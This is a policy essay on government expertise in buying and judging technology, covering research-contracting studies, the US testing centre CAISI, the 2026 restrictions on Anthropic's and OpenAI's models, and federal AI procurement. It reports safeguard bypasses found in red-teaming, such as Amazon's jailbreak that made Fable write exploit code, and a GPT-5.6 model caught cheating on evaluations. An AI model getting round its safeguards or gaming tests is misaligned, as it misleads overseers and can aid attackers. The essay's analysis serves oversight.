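A buyer of research cannot compare prices for identical items, because nobody has made the item before. Studies of research contracts therefore mostly count patents. US rules make this easier. A company that invents something under a federal contract must disclose the invention and apply for a patent to be sure of keeping its rights, and the patent must name the contract.

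*Public contracting for private innovation* (Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2019) compares two ways the US government funds research at companies. After awarding a grant, officials have little to do with the work, but under a cooperative agreement they monitor the project closely and have much more say over how it proceeds. The paper also uses data on the technical expertise of government staff at each location. Agencies used cooperative agreements more often where their local scientists knew the field, and these agreements produced more patents.

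ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2018), which cites an earlier version of the paper, says a cooperative agreement was 28 percent more likely to lead to patents than the same project would have been as a grant. Officials chose the type of agreement, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers corrected for that choice. The officials also often had both knowledge of the field and the right to intervene, so the comparison does not show how they would have done with only the right to intervene.

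Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2021), in *Buyers' role in innovation procurement*, studied 1,750 research contracts that US agencies awarded between 2006 and 2012. The contracts were worth $10.8 billion in total, and most were military. The researchers looked at what happened when a manager in the buying office died. Personnel records don't show who managed which contract, so the researchers counted deaths among employees who were aged 45 or under and earned at least $50,000. These employees were likely to be managers, and their deaths were likely to be unexpected.

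Deaths in the six months before an agency awarded a contract led to fewer patents. Deaths after the award had a much weaker effect, and deaths among other employees had none. This suggests that buyers of research have most of their influence while deciding what to ask for and whom to choose, which fits the finding about project heads in California.

Decarolis and colleagues report that a 1 percent increase in the share of relevant employees who died cut patents per contract by 32.3 percent. I would trust the direction of this result more than its size. On average, only one in 10,000 of these employees died in the six months, and a full percentage point is almost five times the share at the 99th percentile. Most contracts also produced no patents, so they had to add a tiny number to every patent count before taking its logarithm. They acknowledge that a different number would change the size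 of the effect, though not its direction.

### What one more contracting officer adds

*Bureaucratic Frictions and Innovation Procurement* (Giuffrida and Raiteri, 2023) examines whether overworked buyers get less from research contracts. It covers 1,970 contracts, worth $9.6 billion, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory awarded between 2005 and 2012. The work ranged from basic science to prototypes. The buyers were contracting officers, who draft the request for proposals, choose the supplier and sign the contract.

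The ideal experiment would assign extra officers to some offices at random and count patents. Comparing offices that have many officers with those that have few does not work, because managers who expect difficult projects hire more officers. Difficult projects also produce fewer patents, so the extra officers may seem to achieve nothing.

Giuffrida and Raiteri used retirement to get around this. Suppose 20 of an office's staff will be eligible to retire next year, so the manager begins to recruit replacements. Whether people actually retire depends largely on their health, their spouse's plans and other private matters. If only four retire, the office has more staff than the manager planned, for reasons unrelated to its research. The researchers estimated how much the number of officers changed because of such gaps between expected and actual retirements, and then tested whether patents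 rose with that part of the change alone. They also compared each officer with the same officer in other years, so that a talented officer in a well-staffed office would not distort the result.

The study found that one more officer raised the chance that a contract would lead to a patent by 2.5 percentage points. The average chance was 8.9 percent, so this is an increase of about 28 percent.

The 2.5 points come from a much larger hypothetical change. The model implies that going from 32 officers, the average, to about 87 would raise the chance of a patent by 142 percentage points, which is impossible. Giuffrida and Raiteri divided this by the 55 extra officers:

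142 ÷ 55 ≈ 2.6 percentage points per officer, which they give as 2.5.

Applying the same model to a step from 32 officers to 33 gives about 4.4 points. Even with the study's own conversion, the usual margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 4.7 points. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that extra staff help, but weak evidence of how much.

The result also depends heavily on the retirement method, because an ordinary comparison with the same controls found no clear effect. Only about a fifth of those eligible to retire did so in a given year, and an experienced manager would presumably expect most to stay. The gap may therefore partly measure how many veterans an office has. If so, some of the benefit comes from experience rather than spare time. Giuffrida and Raiteri report that their results hold when they use actual retirements instead, which answers part of this objection.

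The benefit was concentrated in already overloaded offices and in the last three months of the fiscal year, when officials hurry to spend their budgets. It appeared for small companies and those new to federal research contracts, but not for large, experienced ones. Giuffrida and Raiteri think that officers with more time give small or new companies better guidance before they submit proposals. In the minority of cases where they could check, better-staffed offices did allow more time for proposals. Frontier developers are large, though some are fairly new to government work, so it is unclear which group they resemble.

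This study and the one on managers' deaths are not independent. Giuffrida and Raiteri worked on both, and both use contract and patent data from the same databases, covering nearly the same years.

### Technical knowledge or time to do the job

The studies are often cited together as evidence that governments need expertise, but they measure different things.

| Study | What differs between buyers | What this mainly reflects |
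|---|---|---|
| Best and colleagues, Russian purchases | Which official and organisation did the buying | An unknown mix of skills |
| Decarolis and colleagues, US services and works | Survey answers about the bureau | Management and cooperation |
| Liscow and colleagues, California roads | Engineers' unexplained pay; retirements | Experience, both technical and contractual |
| Bruce and colleagues, US research funding | Local technical expertise; type of agreement | Technical knowledge and authority |
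| Decarolis and colleagues, US research contracts | Deaths of likely managers | Loss of management and specialist knowledge |
| Giuffrida and Raiteri, Air Force research | Number of contracting officers | Staff time |

Only Bruce and his co-authors measured technical knowledge directly, and they found that it is associated with a type of agreement that works better. In the study of managers' deaths, the effect was clearer in the Army and Air Force than in the Navy, which relies less on technically trained project managers. This is weak evidence that technical knowledge matters. But the same study found no benefit in offices whose staff rated their own skills highly, perhaps because people are poor judges of their own skills.

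The Air Force laboratory result fits Kelman's view that buying is a skill separate from knowing the technology at least as well as it fits Kettl's view. Contracting officers are not usually scientists, yet having more of them seemed to help. An agency could therefore improve its results by hiring more contracting officers and still be unable to tell whether a company's research is any good.

### Price, delay and patents are not direction

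Price, delay and overruns are good measures when everyone agrees on what the government should buy, but they are weak evidence of whether it ordered the right thing. Patents show that a company invented something, but not that the government needed it. Stockholm School of Economics' *Can public procurement drive innovation?* notes that government purchasing seems to encourage mostly incremental innovation rather than breakthroughs. The research survey it summarises, *Public procurement as an innovation policy* (2025) by Chiappinelli, Giuffrida and Spagnolo, concludes that such purchasing can work, but that researchers need to investigate further before they can be confident.

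Some of these measures count against a buyer who does the job well. Studies of services and roads treat renegotiations and changes to work in progress as signs of failure, which they often are. But a smart buyer sometimes has to change the work, as Rickover did when he replaced the *Seawolf*'s reactor. Such a dataset would have recorded the replacement as a delay and an overrun.

The comparison of grants with cooperative agreements comes closest to testing whether officials can steer research, because the two differ in how much say officials have while the work is under way. But the outcome it measures is the number of patents. None of the studies records whether an official asked a company to change course, whether the company did so, or whether the official was right. A government that wants a frontier developer to change its plans would need to know these things. Some programmes did keep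 suitable records, such as the numbered directives that the Air Force and the Aerospace Corporation issued to contractors in the 1960s, but none of these studies uses them.

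## The US testing centre and the release decisions of 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models days after their release and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. None of the statistical studies records a government directing a frontier developer in this way.

The government used its power over exports in the first case and its influence in the second. It was not buying anything in either case, so contracting skill mattered little. But officials still had to know what was wrong with a model, what the company should change, and when the change was good enough. The civilian office best equipped to tell them was a small testing centre in the Commerce Department.

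### CAISI's people and money

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, when Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI.

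CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

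Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a protected model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about whether it could have carried the request out. CAISI can also test in classified facilities and bring in specialists from other agencies. All of this depends on the developers' consent, because no federal law requires them to hand over a model or act on what CAISI finds.

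The number of evaluations is weak evidence of their quality, but one result from 2025 is more informative. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and built an attack that bypassed the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), an unofficial summary of OpenAI's account. CAISI could evaluate the product and get it changed, at least when the company also wanted the change.

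CAISI also uses outsiders. It worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 percent. Models often answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale says the government chose chemistry as the subject and should be the one to interpret the results and make policy. That is close to the division of labour the National Research Council recommended for buildings. Scale hopes to build many more such tests for the government, so it has an interest in presenting the partnership as an example to follow.

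Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as small but widely thought to have some of the best technical people in Washington. It reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than three times as many staff.

Reported figures for CAISI's budget differ because only some include a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. CAISI receives the loan over two years, at $5 million a year. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) excludes the loan and gives a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer includes it and gives about $15 million for 2026, with AISI receiving almost six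 times as much.

The two comparisons give similar figures for AISI: $80 million (eight times $10 million) and a little under $90 million (almost six times $15 million). For CAISI, the lower figure of $10 million is the better guide to what it can count on, because the loan is temporary.

Even $15 million is small compared with what a developer spends on testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, for that model alone, the company used computing power equal to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for ways around the model's safeguards. At one to two dollars an hour, this one kind of test would have cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million, or 7 to 14 percent of CAISI's yearly appropriation.

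CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its technical work. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

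CAISI also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed the details of its newest testing agreements from a website without saying why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

### Executive Order 14409

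Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic. Most of it concerns defending computer systems against attackers who use AI. Section 3 describes how the government could examine a powerful model before its release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process.

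1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models reach the threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the civilian cybersecurity agency, but does not need their agreement.
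3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

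The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait considerably longer. Everything is voluntary, and nothing in the section authorises officials to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The NSA is a sensible choice for judging cyber capabilities. It collects foreign intelligence from communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it employs many people who know how attackers break into computers. The government as a whole therefore knows more about AI and hacking than CAISI's budget suggests. But the order does not mention CAISI, and gives its parent, NIST, only a consulting role. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

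The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no expert outside the process can catch an error. It also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train a model on the questions and make its score meaningless. But an outside assessor with a security clearance could still review the tests, so that risk doesn't justify leaving them unchecked. It doesn't justify keeping the criteria for trusted partners secret either.

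The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service says the order did not make clear who would do technical work, such as building the benchmarks, or what resources they would have. In early June the government had a plan for judging frontier models, but it had no threshold to use.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

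Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model in any country, including its own foreign employees. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

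The government did not publish the letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), but an official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The formal decision was therefore Lutnick's, but what he based it on is much harder to establish.

According to Anthropic, the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also builds its own models, so officials could not assume that the report was either disinterested or hostile and had to judge it on its technical merits.

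On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's later tests of other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

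If those results are right, withdrawing Fable did very little to stop anyone from using the technique, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it used, so anyone with a copy of Amazon's report, including the government, could repeat the comparison.

The administration's fullest explanation came from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. In July testimony to a House committee, reported by S&P Global (2026), he said the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, but said a phone call had not been the basis for the letter. techpartner.news' *US lifts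 curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes the wider worry as misuse by military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries.

When committee members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were the job of another part of the department, and named CAISI. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application. The Defense and Energy departments both have technical staff who might have asked useful questions about Amazon's report.

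Kessler's testimony is the best evidence on the public record, but it leaves open what CAISI found and whether it reported its findings before Lutnick signed the letter. Transformer, relying partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, says CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic shut it down, and that Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities. It concludes that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a contest among people with access to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have had less influence than they did.

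That account is plausible but may be slanted, because people who talk to reporters about a power struggle usually took part in it or wanted one side to win. Transformer's article is also an argument for giving CAISI more authority, and this version of events supports that argument.

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restrictions on everyone else, according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the danger that a model reaches people who should not have it. Fable returned the next day. Transformer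 says that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing.

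The promises may be more useful to the government than the classifier, which blocks something that weaker models will apparently do anyway. Extra computing power would help a centre with CAISI's budget a great deal. But CAISI would then be testing Anthropic's models partly on Anthropic's machines and with Anthropic's engineers present, which is the kind of dependence the Bell Report warned against.

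CAISI's contribution is clearest at the end of the episode, though only by Anthropic's account. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the letter and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that only a small group of partners would get GPT-5.6 at first, according to two unnamed people cited by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati. OpenAI itself said that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request.

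Other details are less well supported. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing an unnamed source, says the request came from two White House offices, one led by the national cyber director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. It also reports that Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* repeats a report that the administration would approve OpenAI's early customers one by one. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who those customers were.

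The same source told Axios that the government acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's own tests gave some grounds for concern. It rated the model "High" for cyber risk, one level below its top rating, "Critical". In tests on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing it in stages. But it also said, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that government control of access should not become the "long-term default".

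CAISI carried out further tests during the preview, according to the source for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed to answer questions. The source said the administration then gave the company a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official said that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory approval and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

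Both descriptions may be accurate. OpenAI did not legally need permission, but the Commerce Department had just shut down a rival's models with a single letter, so ignoring the request would have been a large risk. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the voluntary process.

It is hard to tell what difference CAISI's tests made. OpenAI was already describing stronger safeguards when it announced the preview, so the later tests cannot have prompted them, although they may have led to smaller fixes. Altman had told staff at the start that he hoped to release the model a couple of weeks later, and the full release came about two weeks after the preview. That timing would fit either thorough tests that found nothing serious or tests that were a formality.

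Transformer considers CAISI's part in this decision marginal too. It notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, since a company may not be able to publish what CAISI finds in classified tests.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration turned to self-regulation on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to contemporary reports by the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called the accord "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press reports that by November his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies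 were complying with it.

Outside auditors can supply expertise that the government lacks, but a developer that hires an auditor can limit what the auditor sees or stop using it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group that works on technology, asks what role is left for government testers if companies choose their own auditors. Government testers may still be needed to judge the auditors' work, especially since the developers are paying for it.

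On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Hindustan Times describes the force's membership and tasks, based on media reports of its charter. The table adds what each person did before joining the government or, for the two outside participants, what they are best known for.

| Person | Role in the Force | Background |
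|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Chair | Corporate lawyer; former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair | Lawyer; former solicitor general of Virginia |
| Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering | Vice chair | Former Uber executive |
| Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office | Vice chair | Venture capitalist |
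| JD Vance, vice president | Member | Lawyer, venture capitalist and senator |
| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | Member | Army National Guard officer and television host |
| David Sacks, former AI adviser | Outside participant | Technology investor |
| Condoleezza Rice, former secretary of state | Outside participant | Political scientist |

None of them is known for building or testing AI models, but that matters less if they have technical staff to rely on. James Webb, NASA's administrator during Apollo, was a lawyer too, but he had engineers to send into North American's factory. Clayton could do something similar if he had the staff, and Kupor could help find them because his office sets many of the rules for federal hiring.

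The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do, so the report should arrive in February or March 2027, depending on when the 120 days began. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a rule would help officials judge models. In June, the government learned about the weakness in Fable from another company's report.

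CAISI's place in this arrangement is unclear. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials there could tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the link could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, since experts who work closer to the president may find it easier to get a hearing but harder to give unwelcome advice. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed its findings.

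### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

CAISI was well able to investigate the question in Amazon's report, which was whether Fable gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. Testers with the report and a few public models could probably have answered it quickly. If Anthropic is right about CAISI's view of the old safeguards, the government shut down a model that its own testers thought was very well protected.

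That does not prove Lutnick ignored them. CAISI may have reached its view only after the letter, during the two weeks of talks. It may also have assessed how strong the safeguards were rather than whether they were strong enough. Even extraordinarily strong safeguards may not be enough for a model that is better at hacking than almost any human expert, as Anthropic says Mythos 5 is. Officials could have accepted the testers' opinion and still decided that even a small chance of failure was too much.

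There is a reasonable case for acting first. The government could lift an export control within weeks, as it did, but it could not undo the harm if a hostile intelligence service used the model in the meantime. However, Anthropic had already built its safeguards to withstand some bypasses, and it produced the new classifier in less than three weeks. Officials could have asked for the classifier first and kept the export control in reserve, but they would have needed to tell Anthropic what they wanted fixed. By the company's account, they did not do this in their letter.

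So the government seems to have been weaker at specifying than at evaluating. It had testers and it had a way to stop a release, but nobody had settled which findings should trigger the decision to use it. In part, the whole field lacked this knowledge. Anthropic admits that governments and developers have no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on four questions:

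- how much the bypass adds to what an attacker can already do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it

Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first of these questions. The questions are sensible, but for now the companies are writing the standard for when the government should restrict their products. A few good specialists at CAISI could write a first version, so this gap is due more to who has been assigned the work than to a lack of money.

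Other gaps are harder to fill. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world. A test that looks only at the final result can miss a serious mistake made along the way. Models can also cheat on tests, and more staff at CAISI would not have solved that problem by July. OpenAI reports that METR, a non-profit that specialises in measuring what AI models can do, caught GPT-5.6 cheating so often that it did not regard its main result as a robust measurement.

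The case that the government failed to use what it knew is therefore fairly strong for Mythos and Fable, though it relies on Anthropic's own statements and anonymous sources. It is weaker for GPT-5.6, because CAISI seems to have finished its tests before the release. The government could settle most of this by publishing the dates and conclusions of CAISI's reports, which it could do without revealing how to attack a model.

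The government's division of resources does not suggest that it plans to rely more on CAISI. Kessler's bureau can restrict a model but looks to CAISI for the technical assessment. The bureau has $122 million for enforcement, about 12 times CAISI's yearly appropriation, and has asked for $301 million. CAISI has been losing staff and must compete with frontier developers for recruits. Bell's group worried about government scientists being left with routine work, but specialists may also leave if their work is interesting and nobody acts on it.

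## US agencies as customers of AI companies

Most federal officials who deal with AI companies do so as customers, buying software that reads benefit claims, compares faces at airports or searches aerial images for targets. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, about five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

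GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers how five agencies buy AI: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Commerce, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. It examines 13 purchases in depth, drawing on 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and early 2025 and interviews with the officials in charge. None of the 13 came from Commerce, where GAO looked mainly at government-wide work such as CAISI's. GAO chose agencies that had relatively mature AI purchases, used AI in decisions with serious consequences, or helped others buy it. Agencies with less experience may therefore be worse at buying AI.

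Officials at all five told the auditors that they had too little access to data scientists, software engineers and similar experts. Some said they needed these experts to write requirements and compare proposals. Others needed them to set performance measures and check the work after the contract was signed. At the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, a team that buys software to spot unusual network activity relies on experts to oversee the vendor. The team had trouble getting these experts, and parts of the purchase ran late.

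The auditors' method makes this agreement look a little stronger than it is. They started from problems that most of the agencies had mentioned, grouped the most common ones into six areas, and then confirmed each area with all five agencies. Their findings are good evidence that the shortage is widespread, but they don't show how severe it is or how much money it has wasted. Officials may also prefer to blame their own mistakes on a lack of staff.

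### Choosing a supplier at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a system called Automated Decision Support to help assess veterans' benefits claims. VA officials told GAO that they had struggled to write effective evaluation factors, the criteria for comparing bids, because they had little technical expertise. In a formal competition, an agency has to announce these factors in advance and judge the bids by them, so a bad factor is hard to correct once the bids are in.

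GAO does not describe the factors VA chose, but a hypothetical example shows how they can go wrong. Suppose the software has to find medical records that support a claim, and 5 percent of the records do. VA decides to compare bidders by accuracy, the share of records that each program sorts correctly. A program that never finds anything will be right 95 percent of the time. A much better program finds 80 percent of the useful records and wrongly flags 8 percent of the others. Its accuracy is

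0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.914, or 91.4 percent.

The useless program wins. A data scientist would probably notice this at once and ask for separate scores for missed evidence and false alarms.

The White House budget office's 2025 guidance on buying AI tells agencies that carry out independent evaluations to use test data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the data the system will process in use. It also tells them to assemble teams with the relevant expertise, which is hard for an agency that employs few people who have it.

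VA did better at judging another AI product, a program that read veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost, and dropped it in January 2023, before it went into regular use. But they didn't write down what they had learned, even though VA has several other AI purchases for preventing suicide.

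### Missing tests and missing records

In other cases, officials knew what they wanted but their contracts did not give them the right to it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted software to help local communities plan for natural disasters. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract, which limited the terms it could add, so it could not require the vendor to test the software after the award.

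Another FEMA team found that a program for assessing storm damage from the air had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. The team told the vendor but kept no record, and FEMA renewed the contract for 12 months. Colleagues using the same program elsewhere might not have known about the fault. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO in February 2026 that FEMA no longer uses either product.

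GAO examined AI purchases at four agencies, and none required staff to record the lessons they learned. Officials at these agencies said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. This makes a shortage of experts more harmful, because what one expert learns doesn't reach the next team.

The Pentagon's work on Maven is the best example of a buyer improving. Maven uses AI to pick out possible targets in imagery for people to assess. The Pentagon first funded it without clear requirements, to get the technology quickly, and officials then found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. They told GAO that they later formed teams of computer scientists, software engineers and testers, tried out several companies on small contracts before making larger commitments, and began writing performance measures into new contracts.

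The Army also rejected a company's proposal to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet. Army officials are looking for a cheaper kind of licence. Rejecting the offer took mostly contracting skill, although someone also had to judge that the software was not worth the price.

### Counting the government's AI experts

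Nobody knows how many AI experts the federal government employs, and the published figures cover quite different groups of people. Federal personnel records classify people by occupation, and GAO has recommended that the personnel office create or update an occupational category for AI work.

The National Science Foundation (NSF, 2024) gives the widest estimate of the federal AI workforce. It combined federal job categories, estimates of how much AI work people in each category do, and online career profiles. Its data predate President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which started a hiring surge. A White House task force reported on the surge in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, which FEDmanager summarises in *"Unprecedented" Interest in Federal AI Jobs*. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2024) gave a total after the first year. Government Executive covered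 two fellowship programmes that bring technologists into agencies for one or two years, and Brookings counted job listings.

| Source | Figure | Who or what it includes |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | At least 10,000 people | Anyone who has AI skills or does AI tasks at work, whatever the job title |
| *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* | More than 150 hired by the end of March 2024 | "AI and AI-enabling" roles |
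| OPM | More than 250 hired in the first year | "AI practitioners" who joined in the surge |
| Government Executive | 114 people expected in 2024 | Fellows in two programmes, about 75 percent of them working on AI |
| Brookings | 318 listings in 2024 | Technical job listings that mention AI |

These figures cannot be added together because some of the fellows were probably also part of the surge, and a listing may lead to several hires or none. Even counts of the same kind of thing vary widely with the definition used. NSF found about 1,000 AI-focused federal job postings a year, roughly three times Brookings' figure for 2024.

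NSF's figure of 10,000 is also a poor guide to how many people could judge a vendor's model, because it includes anyone who uses AI skills at work. The surge's roles went beyond building and testing models to include managing AI projects, training other staff and dealing with legal questions. Those jobs are useful, but a lawyer who understands the misuse of AI would not necessarily have spotted the flaw in the accuracy score.

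Even on the generous definition, the surge added only about 2.5 percent to NSF's estimate. FEDmanager reports that agencies wanted to hire at least 500 more people, and that the task force expected them to do so between September 2024 and September 2025. Trump took office in the middle of that period, revoked Biden's order and began to shrink the federal workforce.

It is not clear how many of the new experts left. Brookings points to departures from the U.S. Digital Service, a White House team that helped agencies with technology, and to cuts at 18F, a similar group in GSA, but gives no headcount for either. Federal employees are easier to dismiss during probation, which can last up to three years depending on the agency. At least a quarter of the AI job listings since 2016 appeared in 2024 or later, so many of the people hired through them would have been on probation when the cuts began.

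Recruitment also fell. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, the government posted 160 full-time job listings that explicitly required AI expertise. That is about 130 a year, well under half the 2024 rate if the two counts use the same definition.

Brookings also interviewed current and former technologists at eight agencies. Several who had turned a pilot project into a working system said they needed a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment. Their problem was therefore partly a lack of authority, as it was for the engineers at NASA and the Coast Guard whose managers did not act on their warnings.

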